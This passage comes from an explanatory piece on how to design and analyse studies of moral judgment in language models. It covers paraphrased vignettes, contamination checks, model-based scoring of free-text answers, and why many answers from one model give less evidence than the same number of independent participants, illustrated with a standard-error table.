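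Each version also needs many paraphrases, perhaps 20, with the same set for both dates. To check whether a model is recalling published results, researchers could include the old taboo stories about the flag, the siblings and the dog alongside the new ones. If the effect appeared only for the old stories, the model probably learned it from the published studies.

Severity and reasons need separate scores, because the same average verdict can go with different reasons. In Wu and Dreher's study, models and people both rated the doctor's character more favourably when the doctor reported the fraud. But every model also rated the doctor's wish to help others as stronger, by 0.65 to 3.52 points, while people's ratings of that motive barely changed (−0.01).

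Free-text answers would avoid much of the trouble with "yes" and "no". Huang had models state their decisions in their own words and used other models to classify the answers. Two families of judging models agreed on 99.3% of the answers that both scored, and the results had a median correlation of 0.87 with graded ratings. In a test of distance, one judging model could score the severity of the verdict. Another, given the answer with the date and verdict removed, could record whether the answer cites the rule, the excuse or both.

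Those citations should not be the main result, because the reasons a model gives may not be what produced its verdict. A model may mention the broken machine and still condemn the technician just as harshly as it would have without that excuse. Comparing its verdicts with and without the excuse gives better evidence of how much the excuse counts.

As in human studies, researchers would also need a neutral measure of how abstract the model's language is before they could attribute any effect to construal level.

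### Thousands of answers from one model

Asking a model to judge the technician 10,000 times is more like questioning one person 10,000 times than questioning 10,000 people. The answers vary because the model picks each word partly at random, but they all share the peculiarities of the same training, and collecting more answers cannot average those out.

Some answers hardly vary. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same ratings of duty in all 200 responses in some of Wu and Dreher's conditions. *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* (2023) also found reduced variation in GPT-3.5's answers to a set of psychology studies designed for people. Having the model answer as a different invented person each time doesn't solve the problem. Wu and Dreher varied the invented person's age, gender and student status, and an age difference of nearly 16 years changed the ratings by at most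 0.22 points.

The number of stories usually limits precision more than the number of answers does. Suppose the effect of distance varies between stories with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and repeated answers to one prompt vary with a standard deviation of 1 point. The standard error of the average effect is then:

standard error = √(0.5² / stories + 2 × 1² / (stories × answers))

Here "answers" means the number of answers to each version of a story, with one near and one far version.

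| Stories | Answers per version | Total answers | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 200 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 20,000 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 10 | 2,000 | 0.07 |

With ten stories, collecting a hundred times as many answers reduces the error by only a quarter, while using ten times as many stories reduces it by two thirds. A researcher who treated the 20,000 answers as 20,000 independent participants would calculate an error of about 0.014, one eleventh of the correct value, and could easily mistake a chance difference between ten stories for a general pattern in how models judge. Huang avoids this by using the dilemma as the unit of analysis, so that 1.35 million answers count as evidence from at most 18 dilemmas in each comparison.

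Likewise, a result from one model describes only that model, and ten models trained on much the same text provide less evidence than ten independent models would. To support claims about language models in general, a study would need to test models from different developers and report each model's results separately.
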